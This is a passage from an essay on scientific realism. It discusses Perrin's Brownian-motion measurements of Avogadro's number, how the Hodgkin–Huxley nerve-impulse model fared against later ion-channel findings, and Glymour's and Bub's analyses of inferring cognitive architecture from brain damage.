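Perrin began with a different consequence of the same ideas. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. In oxygen at 0 °C, the density halves with every 5 kilometres. If visible grains also obey the gas laws, a suspension of them should thin out in the same way, but over a much shorter distance because the grains are heavier. If the concentration halves with every twentieth of a millimetre, a hundred million times less than 5 kilometres, then a grain must weigh a hundred million times as much in water as an oxygen molecule does, so weighing the grain gives the weight of the molecule.

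Perrin needed grains of equal size. He made grains from gamboge, a yellow plant resin, and from mastic, a colourless one, and sorted them by repeatedly spinning the suspension in a centrifuge. After several months, one kilogram of gamboge had given him a few tenths of a gram of good grains. He measured the density of the resin in three ways and got 1.1942, 1.194 and 1.195. He also found the radius in three ways, by measuring rows of grains lying side by side, weighing a known number of grains, and timing how fast a cloud of them sank.

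Counting was harder, since hundreds of grains kept moving in and out of view. Perrin put a disc with a pinhole in the microscope so that he saw no more than five or six grains at a time, and counted them each time a shutter opened. A count of 13,000 gamboge grains at four evenly spaced heights gave concentrations in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. If the concentration fell by the same fraction at each step, the proportions would be 100, 48, 23 and 11.1. Photographs of larger mastic grains at levels 6 micrometres apart showed 1,880, 940, 530 and 305 grains, compared with an expected 1,880, 995, 528 and 280.

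He and his colleagues then varied the experiment, using grains whose volumes differed by a factor of 50 and replacing the water with glycerine that was 125 times more viscous. The grains were lighter than the glycerine, so they collected at the top, as the theory required. N stayed between 65 and 72 × 10²² throughout. The most careful series, with 17,000 grains of radius 0.367 micrometres, gave 68.2 × 10²².

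To measure displacements, Perrin marked a grain's position on paper every 30 seconds. One set of 500 displacements had a root-mean-square length of 7.84 micrometres in the horizontal plane. This length combines motion along two axes, so ⟨x²⟩ along one axis is half its square, or 30.7 square micrometres. With a grain radius of 0.367 micrometres and water at 20 °C, Einstein's relation gives N ≈ 69 × 10²². Perrin's own figure from his best series was 68.8 × 10²². Other series used grains whose masses differed by a factor of 15,000 and also gave N near 70 × 10²².

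Einstein had also predicted how much a grain should rotate, which nobody had measured. Small grains turn too fast to follow and have no marks, so Perrin grew mastic spheres 13 micrometres across, some of which had visible flaws inside. He suspended them in a urea solution of the same density. Using 69 × 10²² for Avogadro's number, he expected a typical rotation of 14 degrees in a minute, and he measured 14.5.

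These tests could have contradicted Einstein's theory. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed Brownian motion and got results that clearly disagreed with it. Perrin was struck by how readily people then assumed that the theory rested on some unsupported hypothesis. He thought Henri's method was sound but did not know what had gone wrong.

### Thirteen routes to one number

Perrin ended his book with a table of thirteen values of N from very different phenomena.

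| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian motion: distribution of grains by height | 68.3 |
| Brownian motion: displacements | 68.8 |
| Brownian motion: rotations | 65 |
| Brownian motion: diffusion | 69 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point | 75 |
| Blueness of the sky | 60 (marked as doubtful) |
| Spectrum of a glowing black body | 64 |
| Charged droplets in a gas | 68 |
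| Radioactivity: electric charge of the particles | 62.5 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 |

The helium entry comes from counting atoms, and it uses no resin and hardly any theory of gases. Radium emits helium atoms, each of which makes a tiny flash on a suitable screen or a jerk in an electrometer needle. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted these and found that a gram of radium by itself emits 34 billion atoms a second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. Chemists collected the gas and found 39 cubic millimetres a year. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so N is about 62 × 10²². A similar experiment with polonium gave 65 × 10²².

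The highest value in the table is 25 per cent above the lowest, a narrow range for a number that nobody could previously have determined by looking at grains. As Perrin pointed out, before his experiments the grains might, for all anyone knew, have shown no measurable thinning with height, which would have made N close to zero, or have all ended up on the bottom, which would have made it close to infinity.

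The agreement matters because Perrin, like the reader of Descartes's coded letter, could adjust very little. The molecular theory leaves one number to be found by measurement. Once any one of the thirteen phenomena has been used to find it, the theory predicts the measurements for the other twelve.

The table has weaknesses. The modern value of N is 60.2 × 10²², so Perrin's two best results from grains, which agreed to within 1 per cent, were both about 13 per cent too high. Their agreement did not rule out an error that affected both. The thirteen routes are also not fully independent. The four radioactive values all rise in proportion to the number of particles counted, so a miscount would have shifted them together. But no single mistake of that kind could have made the radioactive values agree with those from resin and from the light of a furnace.

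### What the agreement proves

The Nobel committee gave Perrin the 1926 physics prize for settling the long dispute over whether molecules exist. Ostwald had already conceded that they do. Philosophers have since disagreed about what exactly Perrin's experiments established.

Wesley Salmon thought that the agreement pointed to a common cause. If two students hand in the same essay and neither copied from the other, they probably both copied from a third source. Similarly, resin grains and decaying radium don't influence each other, yet experiments on both give the same value of N. This is what one would expect if matter consists of molecules, and it would be an astonishing coincidence otherwise.

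The argument is not circular, even though each calculation of N assumes that there are molecules to count. That assumption guarantees only that each experiment will yield some number, not that the numbers will agree. Peter Achinstein reconstructed Perrin's reasoning in terms of probability. On his account, the successes of chemistry and the work on excluding other causes of Brownian motion had already made molecules fairly probable, and the values of N in the table raised that probability further. The strength of the argument therefore depends partly on how well the earlier work excluded other causes.

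Bas van Fraassen, a constructive empiricist, thinks Perrin gave the kinetic theory "empirical grounding" but didn't prove that molecules exist. On his view, a theory that mentions quantities nobody can measure is unsatisfactory as empirical science. The kinetic theory had been in that position until Perrin connected Avogadro's number, N, to different kinds of measurements, which agreed. Maddy reports that van Fraassen thinks this put an end to the idea that physics might do better with some rival to atomic models.

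Perrin had seen that one could take such a view. Eliminating N from thirteen equations leaves twelve that mention only perceptible things. One of them uses the brightness of the yellow light at the mouth of a furnace of molten iron to predict how fast grains will diffuse in water. Somebody could accept all twelve without mentioning molecules, which in Bunge's terms would turn a translucent-box theory into a black-box one. Perrin answered that nobody would have found these equations without the idea of molecules, and that dropping it now would be like cutting the roots of a living plant.

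That answer shows that the molecular theory was fruitful, which van Fraassen can grant. The twelve equations raise a harder question for him, which is why we can learn anything about grains in water from a furnace. The molecular theory explains this connection, which the equations alone only describe. Van Fraassen would reply that science can succeed without such explanations. Maddy points out that he finds no fault with the experiments or the calculations. She imagines Perrin wondering why anyone who accepts all that evidence would want to describe it so strangely.

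### Alternatives nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford raises an objection that working scientists might worry about themselves. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of, which is a good reason only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford studied the theories of heredity of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, and argued that each man failed to conceive of alternatives that later scientists accepted. He sees no sign that scientists today are better at imagining alternatives. As Maddy explains, he accepts the existence of dinosaurs because people can study how fossils form today, so he isn't objecting to unseen things as such.

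Maddy answers on Perrin's behalf that the biologists were looking for a theory to explain something they hardly understood, whereas Perrin had a theory that had worked in chemistry for a century and put it to a test Einstein had designed for the purpose. Although Perrin's calculations treated molecules as hard elastic balls, which they are not, she has him claim to have confirmed only that matter is made of particles and that the particles move at random.

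Matthias Egg took up the same case in *Expanding Our Grasp* (2016). He limits realism to hidden things that scientists have causal knowledge of, and argues that unconceived alternatives don't threaten belief in these. One of the resin experiments suggests what such knowledge could rest on. Heating a suspension makes the grains jitter more, but this is poor evidence about molecules because heat also makes the water less viscous. The final distribution of grains by height doesn't depend on viscosity. Perrin had his colleague Bruhat observe it in water from −9 °C to 60 °C, and the grains spread upwards with the absolute temperature as predicted, to within about 1 per cent.

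Any alternative that nobody has thought of would have to reproduce that result and also give the same N from radium. It is hard to see how it could without discrete parts of some sort that push the grains about at random. It could easily differ about what the parts are like inside, and physicists did replace the hard elastic balls. Egg's restriction therefore seems right for this case. But Bruhat changed the temperature of the water rather than changing a molecule directly, so the causal evidence still depends on the claim that heat is molecular motion.

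Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, criticises the broader argument that, since past theories failed, present ones will too. He objects that it discounts the evidence for every current science without examining any of it, even though the strength of that evidence varies from case to case. This objection applies less to Stanford, who says which kind of evidence he distrusts, but a defence of atoms still has to examine the atomic evidence in detail.

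### Did later images open the box?

Bigg stresses that Perrin never saw an atom and published very few pictures. By the time he wrote *Atoms*, though, physicists could detect atoms one at a time. Perrin compared the flashes that helium atoms make on a screen to the fire started by a shell that nobody saw in flight. C. T. R. Wilson had also photographed the lines of water droplets that single atoms leave in damp air. Van Fraassen has compared such tracks with the vapour trail of a jet. We can see the jet by looking ahead of the trail or waiting for it to land, but we can't see an electron in either way.

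The scanning tunnelling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built in the early 1980s, comes closer to showing atoms directly. It holds a very sharp needle less than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) above a surface that conducts electricity. A voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current drops roughly tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre added to the gap. The machine moves the needle across the surface, raising and lowering it to keep the current constant, and a computer turns the record of heights into a picture. Single atoms can show up as bumps, but the picture differs from an ordinary photograph because the bumps show where electrons cross easily.

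Hacking (1983), in *Microscopes*, argues that even an ordinary microscope forms its image differently from how people suppose, by diffraction, the bending of light around small objects, as Ernst Abbe explained in 1873. Few biologists know much optics, and Hacking thinks they trust what they see because they learn to interfere with it. For example, they push a fine glass needle through the wall of a cell, watch it go in, and see fluid come out of the tip when they turn a screw. Seeing alone had misled their predecessors, who were still debating in the 1860s whether certain globules were part of living tissue, when they were in fact artefacts of the microscope.

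Hacking's other argument is that agreement between instruments that work on different principles is evidence that what they show is real. An electron microscope shows small dense dots in blood platelets. A fluorescence microscope, which uses light and relies on different physics, shows dots in the same arrangement. If the dots were artefacts, two unrelated processes would have to produce the same false pattern. Perrin's table supports the existence of molecules in the same way, though the agreement is between numbers rather than images.

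Atoms now meet both of Hacking's conditions. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used the needle of a tunnelling microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a very cold nickel surface to spell IBM. Their picture afterwards showed the atoms where they had put them. X-rays provide an independent check. They show that a silicon crystal repeats in cubes 0.5431 nanometres wide, each containing eight atoms. A mole of silicon takes up 12.06 cubic centimetres, and dividing that volume by the volume per atom gives about 6.02 × 10²³, the number Perrin was looking for, without using grains or radium.

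Van Fraassen can still say that nobody has observed an atom, since nobody can see one without an instrument. If observing rules out instruments, no future microscope could open the box either, so step 4 of the black-box argument would be true of atoms by definition and would have no bearing on how well scientists can test claims about them. Eigler and Schweizer did open the box if that means picking out single parts, moving them and finding them where one left them, but they did so with atoms on a cold solid. The jittering of small grains remains some of the most direct evidence for the moving molecules in a glass of water at room temperature.

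## Nerve membranes: a mechanism proposed in 1952 and inspected later

Molecules turned out to be real, but they weren't the hard elastic balls that Perrin assumed in his calculations. In 1952 the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a theory of the nerve impulse that also turned out to be partly right. It combined equations for the impulse with a rough picture of charged particles moving in the membrane of the nerve fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley said at the time that they trusted the equations but thought the picture was probably wrong. Other researchers have since recorded the electrical effect of the moving parts and worked out where most of their atoms are.

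### The impulse and the voltage clamp

A nerve fibre, or axon, is a tube of salty fluid inside a thin membrane. Sodium ions, which are positively charged sodium atoms, are more plentiful outside the tube, and potassium ions are more plentiful inside. At rest, the inside is 60 to 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. An impulse, or action potential, briefly reverses this voltage. The membrane lets sodium in, which raises the inside to roughly +35 millivolts, and then lets potassium out, which makes the inside negative again.

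Hodgkin and Huxley discovered in 1939 that the inside of a nerve fibre becomes positive during an impulse. Huxley (2002), in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, recalled that their full paper of 1945 offered four possible explanations, all of them wrong.

Nerve impulses are hard to study partly because the voltage across the membrane affects how easily ions cross it, and the ions that cross change the voltage. These two effects are hard to separate by watching an ordinary impulse. The voltage clamp separates them by holding the voltage at a chosen level. The experimenter threads an electrode along the inside of a squid's giant axon, which is thick enough to take one, and an electronic circuit supplies whatever current is needed to keep the voltage fixed. That current shows how much charge is crossing the membrane.

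Hodgkin and Huxley then replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, another positive ion, to separate the sodium current from the potassium current. They divided each current by the force driving it to get the membrane's conductance for that ion. When they made the inside less negative and then held the voltage constant, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell. Physiologists call this fall inactivation. The potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high.

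### Equations with a picture attached

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, wrote the total current through the membrane as

I = C · dV/dt + ḡ_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + ḡ_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + ḡ_l (V − V_l).

Here V is the voltage, measured from its resting level, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which these currents would stop. Each ḡ is a constant. For potassium and sodium, it is the membrane's largest possible conductance to that ion. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time.

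The fourth power comes from an asymmetry in the potassium records. After the voltage steps up, the conductance hardly changes at first and then climbs, but it starts falling as soon as the voltage steps back. Hodgkin and Huxley noticed that this would happen if potassium could cross at a site only when four similar particles were all in position, so that the site closed as soon as one of them left. If n is the proportion of particles in position and they move independently, the proportion of sites with all four in position is n⁴.

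The proportion itself obeys a simple equation,

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where α is the rate at which particles move into position and β the rate at which they leave. Both rates depend only on the voltage. When the voltage is constant, n approaches its final value exponentially, with a time constant of 1/(α + β). If n starts at 0 and heads for 1, it reaches 0.095 after a tenth of the time constant, and n⁴ is still below one ten-thousandth. If it starts at 1 and heads for 0, then after the same interval n is 0.905 and n⁴ is 0.67, so a third of the conductance has already gone.

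Suppose n rises from 0.3, close to its resting value in one of Hodgkin and Huxley's axons, to 0.6. Then n⁴ rises 16-fold, from 0.0081 to 0.1296. They put the axon's maximum potassium conductance at 24.31 millimhos per square centimetre, so its potassium conductance would rise from about 0.20 to 3.15. If conductance were proportional to n³ instead, it would rise only eightfold.

For sodium, they imagined that a site conducts only when three activating particles are in position and one inactivating particle is not blocking it. The variable m is the proportion of activating particles in position, and h is the proportion of inactivating particles that are out of the way. Each obeys an equation like the one for n, with its own rates. When the inside becomes less negative, m rises quickly and h falls slowly, so the sodium conductance, which is proportional to m³h, rises and then falls. At rest,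 their formulas give m a value of about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so the conductance is less than a ten-thousandth of its maximum.

Hodgkin and Huxley had better evidence that something charged moves than for the number of particles. Over part of its range, the sodium conductance grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 4 millivolts. Because of thermal motion, a particle with a single charge would need about 25 millivolts for the same effect, so the cause seemed to be something with about six charges, or six single charges acting together.

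They could also reject one mechanism, their own starting point, in which negatively charged carrier molecules ferried sodium across the membrane. These carriers would have to move inwards before releasing any sodium, so a large outward current should have come before the inward one. The records showed no such current, which ruled out this particular carrier but not carriers in general.

### A good fit and a warning

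Hodgkin and Huxley took all their constants from clamped axons and then calculated what an unclamped axon would do. The speed of a travelling impulse was one of the unknowns in the calculation, so they guessed a speed and worked through the impulse step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, and they tried other speeds until the voltage returned to its resting value.

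The calculated impulse agreed well with those in real axons in its shape, size and speed, and in the period afterwards when the fibre is hard to excite. When a disturbance was just large enough to set off an impulse, the voltage dipped to about 6 millivolts from rest in the calculation and about 8 in the experiments. The calculated axon also fired, as real axons often do, when a current that had made its inside more negative than usual suddenly stopped. One failure without a simple explanation was that the calculated axon exchanged too much potassium in each impulse.

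This is strong evidence about how the conductances depend on voltage and time, since Hodgkin and Huxley adjusted nothing to fit the new cases. But any mechanism with the same conductances would have given the same predictions, whether it had four particles per site or none. They themselves wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively had in mind, and added that equations of a very different form would no doubt have done as well.

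Hodgkin and Huxley chose even the exponent partly for convenience. They said a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the potassium records better, because the real conductance took longer to start rising than a fourth power predicts, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the complication. The difference is small. With a fourth power and a time constant of 2 milliseconds, a conductance that starts from zero reaches a tenth of its final value after 1.7 milliseconds, half after 3.7 and nine-tenths after 7.3. With a fifth power and a time constant of 1.8 milliseconds, the times are 1.8, 3.7 and 7.0 milliseconds. In 1960 Kenneth Cole and John Moore made the inside of the axon strongly negative before stepping the voltage up, and the delay became so long that they needed the twenty-fifth power to fit it, though nobody concluded that each site has 25 particles.

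Hodgkin and Huxley could have described sodium with one variable and a more complicated equation, but they used two variables, m and h, because these were simpler to apply. In Moore's terms, they had not identified the machine, because their records fitted several machines that differed in more than their labels.

### From gating currents to crystals

The idea that charged particles move within the membrane could be checked separately, because their movement would produce a small current even if no ions crossed. Hodgkin and Huxley saw no sign of this current and estimated that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the largest sodium current. They inferred that the sites where ions cross must be sparse and that many ions cross at each.

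Researchers first recorded these gating currents in 1973, in muscle and in the squid axon, according to *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*. Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla, who did the squid experiments, had to eliminate the much larger ionic currents and subtract the current that charges the membrane. The remaining current showed that charges inside the membrane move when the voltage changes.

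In the same year, Armstrong, Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas passed a protein-digesting enzyme through the inside of an axon. Pence (2017) notes in *Potential Controversies* that this selectively removed sodium inactivation. The sodium conductance still rose but no longer fell while the voltage was held, so inactivation depends on some part that an experimenter can destroy without disabling the opening mechanism.

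Nobody had yet shown that ions cross the membrane through separate pores, now called ion channels. Bertil Hille, who argued that these pores existed, recalled that at scientific meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent colleagues would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that it implied no mechanism.

Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann provided direct evidence of single channels in 1976. They pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog muscle fibre and recorded from a patch of membrane so small that they could see the current through one channel at a time. The current was a few picoamperes, or trillionths of an ampere. One picoampere is about six million ions a second, far more than a carrier could move one by one. These channels respond to a chemical signal, but in 1980 Fred Sigworth and Neher recorded single sodium channels that respond to voltage, in rat muscle cells.

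The current through each channel switched on and off abruptly, at unpredictable moments. When Sigworth and Neher added up several hundred such records, the total rose and fell smoothly, like the current through a whole cell. This means that n⁴ is the proportion of potassium channels that are open. Clamp records could not show this, because a membrane whose sites opened gradually would have produced the same smooth curve. In the worked example, the proportion of open channels rises from less than 1 in 100 to about 13 in 100.

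Biologists began to read the amino-acid sequences of the channel proteins in the 1980s. The sodium channel is mainly one long protein with four similar domains. *Sodium channel biophysics, late sodium current and genetic arrhythmic syndromes* describes a segment in each domain, called S4, with a positively charged amino acid at every third position. These segments are probably the voltage sensors.

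In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group published the first crystal structure of a potassium channel, which came from a bacterium. The structure showed four identical subunits around a central pore, but this channel has no voltage sensors. In 2003 the group published a structure of a channel that has them, but the sensors were in positions that conflicted with experiments on working channels. The protein had apparently become distorted when the group took it out of its membrane. Their 2005 structure of a channel from rats agreed much better with those experiments. A crystal has no voltage across it, so it shows the channel's parts in only one of their positions.

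### How the 1952 picture fared

| Picture in 1952 | Later finding |
|---|---|
| Sodium and potassium probably cross by separate systems | Correct: they have different channels |
| Charged parts of the membrane move and control the flow | Correct |
| Four similar particles control potassium | Correct in number: four subunits |
| Three particles activate sodium and one inactivates it | Partly correct: four domains, and a separate part that inactivates |
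| Negative particles move from the outer to the inner side | Wrong: positive segments of the protein move outwards |
| The particles move independently of one another | Wrong, at least for sodium |
| Sodium inactivation responds to voltage on its own | Wrong: it depends on the sensors that activate the channel |

The mistake about the sign of the charge is a clear case of underdetermination. A negative charge moving inwards and a positive charge moving outwards produce the same current and respond to voltage in the same way. Researchers could not distinguish them with the voltage clamp or by measuring gating currents, and learned which kind of charge was there only from the protein's sequence.

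Hodgkin and Huxley were partly lucky to get the correct number for potassium, since they thought that five or six might fit better. Their exponent of three for sodium isn't simply a count of sensors, because *Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels* describes all four S4 segments as moving outwards to open the pore. Bezanilla, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Molecular Basis of Sodium Channel Inactivation* that the sensor in the fourth domain sets off inactivation, but by that description it also helps to open the pore.

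The assumption of independence simplified the arithmetic and also constrained the rates at which a channel changes state. If four particles move independently, a channel with none in position gains its first at a rate of 4α, because any of the four may move. It gains the next at 3α, then 2α, then α. The two numbers α and β therefore fix every rate in the sequence. A Markov model, which is like a finite automaton that changes state at random, lets each rate have its own value. If a real channel's rates depart from the proportions that independence requires, the particles influence one another.

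In the 1952 equations, the inactivation variable h depends only on voltage and time, so a channel inactivates at the same rate whether or not its activating particles have moved. In real sodium channels, however, the steps that shut off the flow come after the sensors respond to voltage, and get their voltage dependence from those sensors. As a channel inactivates, part of its gating charge gets stuck and can't return promptly when the voltage returns to its earlier level.

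The enzyme experiment still showed that inactivation has a part of its own, but being able to remove that part separately doesn't mean it acts independently. *Conformations of voltage-sensing domain III* explains that the channel can also inactivate without opening first, after a long, modest change in voltage.

These errors matter when researchers need accurate predictions. *Phenomenological models of NaV1.5* compares equations of the 1952 type with a Markov model for the heart's sodium channel. In the older equations, a single function has to fit both the proportion of channels available at a steady voltage and the speed at which inactivated channels recover, so improving one fit worsens the other. A Markov model can match both more closely.

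The account of how inactivation blocks the flow has changed too. For decades, the standard account was that a ball on a flexible chain of protein swings into the pore and plugs it. According to Bezanilla and colleagues, recent evidence contradicts this for sodium channels. In their account, a short piece of the protein lodges in a pocket beside the pore and makes the surrounding parts rearrange until the pore closes. Hodgkin and Huxley had said only that a particle might block the flow when it reached a certain position, which is vague enough to fit the new account loosely, though not literally.

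### Whether the equations explained the impulse

Philosophers have argued since the 2000s over how much Hodgkin and Huxley had explained by 1952. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver argues that the equations alone explained nothing. He compares them to Ptolemy's circles upon circles, which predicted where the planets would appear without showing why they move. A table of conductances at each voltage and moment would have reproduced the impulse as well as n, m and h do. Equations also don't show what causes what, since the same formula gives a pendulum's period from its length or its length from its period. Craver grants that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about membranes and ionic currents provided a partial explanation, which he calls a sketch. He thinks it became a full explanation when researchers found out how channels work.

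Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that omitting a detail does not always leave a gap in an explanation. On his reading, Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as containing many separate gates, each either open or shut and each responding to voltage independently of the others. This is enough to explain how events at single gates add up to the behaviour of a whole cell, whatever the gates are made of. It was also testable, and the recordings of single channels confirmed it without any knowledge of the channel's structure. The independence Levy describes is between channels, so it is compatible with the discovery that the parts within a sodium channel influence one another.

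Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated this view explicitly, but he finds some evidence for it in their paper. Warming an axon made the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum, as expected if heat speeds up the gates without adding any. This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out sites that open gradually. The idea of separate gates was a reasonable guess in 1952, and much stronger evidence came only later, from recordings made with the glass pipette.

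Pence objects to Craver's comparison with Ptolemy. If the equations did not describe causes, experiments that interfered with the membrane could not have shown them to be wrong, yet such experiments did show that they were wrong about inactivation. He takes the warning to mean that the evidence of the time could not distinguish between two kinds of equation. This reading fits the surrounding text, where Hodgkin and Huxley went straight on to say that simple permeability changes of the kind they had measured were "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated.

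Craver thinks an explanation should enable people to work out what would happen if things were different. Someone with the 1952 equations could work out what happens to the impulse if there is less sodium outside the axon (by changing V_Na) or if a poison stops the sodium current (by setting ḡ_Na to zero). But they couldn't work out from the equations which substance would act as such a poison, or what would happen if a charge in one of the S4 segments were altered. By this standard, Hodgkin and Huxley had explained why the impulse follows from the changes in conductance, but not why the conductances change.

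In *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, deposited in December 2025, Singam and Saraswat side with Craver. They call the model incomplete because it lacks molecular details needed to control the impulse. By that standard, today's account is incomplete too. Pence observes that when physiologists now say a sodium channel undergoes a "conformational change", the phrase often names a step that nobody can yet describe in full, as "inactivation" did in 1952.

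## Brains and a microprocessor: inferring a mechanism from damage

Physiologists used an enzyme to destroy sodium inactivation and saw how a nerve membrane behaves without one of its parts. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, reason in a similar way, but they have to work with whatever damage a stroke or injury has caused. They ask patients to read, name or remember things, and infer how a healthy mind is organised from what the patients can no longer do. In 2017 two researchers tested this kind of reasoning, along with other methods from neuroscience, on a computer chip that engineers already understood.

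### What a double dissociation is

In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca attributed a loss of speech to damage in one area of the brain. Ludwig Lichtheim then drew a diagram of three language centres, in which breaking different connections would produce different disorders. Such diagrams went out of fashion and came back in the 1960s. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, an essay on the logic of inferences from brain damage, explains that the newer diagrams consist of modules, each with its own function, and that the people who draw them no longer try to locate each module in the brain.

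Deficits that occur together are weak evidence for a shared module. Patients with Gerstmann syndrome have trouble with arithmetic and with telling left from right, among other things. Psychologists speculated about how these abilities were related, but each problem can occur without the others. The brain areas involved are close together, so one injury often damages several of them.

Deficits that occur separately are more informative. Some patients can read aloud regular words and made-up ones such as "dake", but not irregular words such as "yacht". This is a dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. The two abilities may depend on different modules, or irregular words may just be harder, so that a weakened system fails on them first. But other patients can read irregular words and not made-up ones, which should not happen if irregular words were simply harder.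 The two opposite dissociations together make a double dissociation.

John Morton and Karalyn Patterson accounted for these patients with a diagram of three routes from print to speech. One route converts letters into sounds by rule, which works for "dake" but not for "yacht". The other two look up the whole word in a mental dictionary, which contains "yacht" but not "dake". Only one of these two passes through the word's meaning, which explains why some patients can read words aloud without understanding them.

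Researchers can sometimes compare such a diagram with the brain. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* describes JB, a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory. Psychologists had proposed a separate system, the phonological loop, that holds speech sounds for a few seconds. JB's injury suggested that this system is also anatomically separate, though the paper leaves open whether the same is true of systems that deal with meaning.

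### Glymour's graphs

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice argued that double dissociations are especially good evidence for separate modules, while others preferred different kinds of evidence. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) thought they should instead ask whether any method could infer the right diagram from patients' deficits, whichever diagram was right.

Glymour treated a diagram as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Some points stand for stimuli, some for responses, and those in between for modules. Each arrow is a pathway for information. A capacity pairs one or more stimuli with a response, as when someone sees a written word and says it. The evidence consists of profiles, which list the capacities that each person has. His main assumptions were:

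- All healthy people have the same graph, and it has no loops.
- Damage removes modules or arrows and never adds any.
- A capacity is either normal or absent, and it survives only if every pathway relevant to it is intact.
- Every possible combination of damage eventually turns up in some patient.

Glymour deliberately assumed simpler conditions than real patients present, because a problem that nobody can solve under easy conditions can't be solved under harder ones. He added that if one intact pathway were enough for a capacity, the graphs would be even harder to identify, but the essential results would be the same.

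Here is a small example. Consider four capacities: repeating a heard word, writing down a heard word, reading a written word aloud and copying a written word. In an architecture that we can call Shared, hearing and sight both feed a single module, which feeds both speech and handwriting. In another, called Chain, hearing and sight feed a first module, the first module feeds a second, and the second feeds speech and handwriting. This is what damage does in each of them:

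| Damage | Capacities left in Shared | Capacities left in Chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | all four |
| Arrow from hearing | reading aloud, copying | reading aloud, copying |
| Arrow from sight | repeating, writing down | repeating, writing down |
| Arrow to speech | writing down, copying | writing down, copying |
| Arrow to handwriting | repeating, reading aloud | repeating, reading aloud |
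| One arrow from a sense and one to a response | one capacity | one capacity |
| Any module, or the arrow between modules | none | none |

Each of the four capacities may be present or absent, so there are sixteen conceivable profiles. Shared and Chain allow the same ten: all four capacities, four different pairs, each capacity alone, and none. So no number of patients could show which architecture is right.

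However, a patient who has lost only the ability to read aloud could rule out both Shared and Chain, because any damage that stops reading aloud in them also stops copying or repeating. A third architecture, Separate, allows this profile. It gives each capacity its own arrow straight from stimulus to response, so all sixteen profiles are possible.

If the only candidates are Shared and Separate, Glymour's method is to conjecture Shared until a patient turns up whose profile it forbids, and Separate from then on. In general, the investigator takes the graphs that allow every profile seen so far, sets aside any that allows all the same profiles as another and more, and picks one of the rest. This method eventually settles on the right answer, but the investigator may never know that it has. Even if Shared is right, they can't rule out that the next patient will have a profile it forbids. Moore's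 experimenter could know when to stop, because there was a known limit on the number of states.

Glymour found that, under his assumptions, patients' profiles could identify many features of the architecture but could never distinguish a graph from one with "functionally redundant structure". Replacing a module with a network of smaller ones leaves the profiles unchanged if every input to the network leads to every output. The graph Chain, for example, is Shared with one module replaced in this way. The number of such alternatives grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a module.

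### Partial damage and Bub's reply

Modules are harder to infer if damage can weaken them without destroying them. Suppose that reading aloud places the heaviest demands on the module in Shared. Slight damage to that module could then remove reading aloud and nothing else, which is the profile that had ruled Shared out. Glymour called identifying modules under these conditions "hopeless" unless investigators have strong prior knowledge of which capacities demand the most of each module.

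Even a double dissociation can then mislead. In another of Glymour's examples, a person names shapes using two modules in sequence. The first handles rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second does the reverse. Slight damage to the first leaves a patient who can name only rectangles, and slight damage to the second leaves one who can name only ovals. This is a double dissociation, yet both tasks use the same modules and connections. An investigator can infer that there are two distinct modules, but not that either task can be done without one of them.

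In *Double Dissociation*, Davies reasonably concludes from such difficulties that the argument from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, not the only possible one. Its strength varies from case to case. The argument is strong for "yacht" and "dake" because English spelling gives readers two obvious ways to find a pronunciation, and each fails on just the words that one group of patients can't read. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect separate routes for ovals and rectangles.

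The philosopher Jeffrey Bub replied to Glymour in the same year. According to *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, he first redefined a capacity as a path through the graph, where Glymour had defined it as a stimulus paired with a response. Under Bub's definition, reading "yacht" and reading "dake" can be two capacities even though both run from the eye to speech. His definition is closer to how neuropsychologists draw their diagrams.

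Bub then declined to count Shared and Chain as rivals. He agreed that we can't distinguish them by patients' deficits, but thought this meant only that we can't tell whether a module consists of smaller ones. He showed that if we treat such pairs as equivalent, and still assume that damage is all or nothing, there is a method that eventually finds the right graph.

To deal with partial damage, Bub assumed that a single quantity describes the state of each module. As that quantity falls, all the tasks that use the module get worse, though at different rates. The two shape modules can't count as one under this rule, because damage to the pair could impair either task first. Bub also used the kinds of errors patients make as evidence, which Glymour had not. He argued that two patients who fail the same task because of damage in different places would make different kinds of errors.

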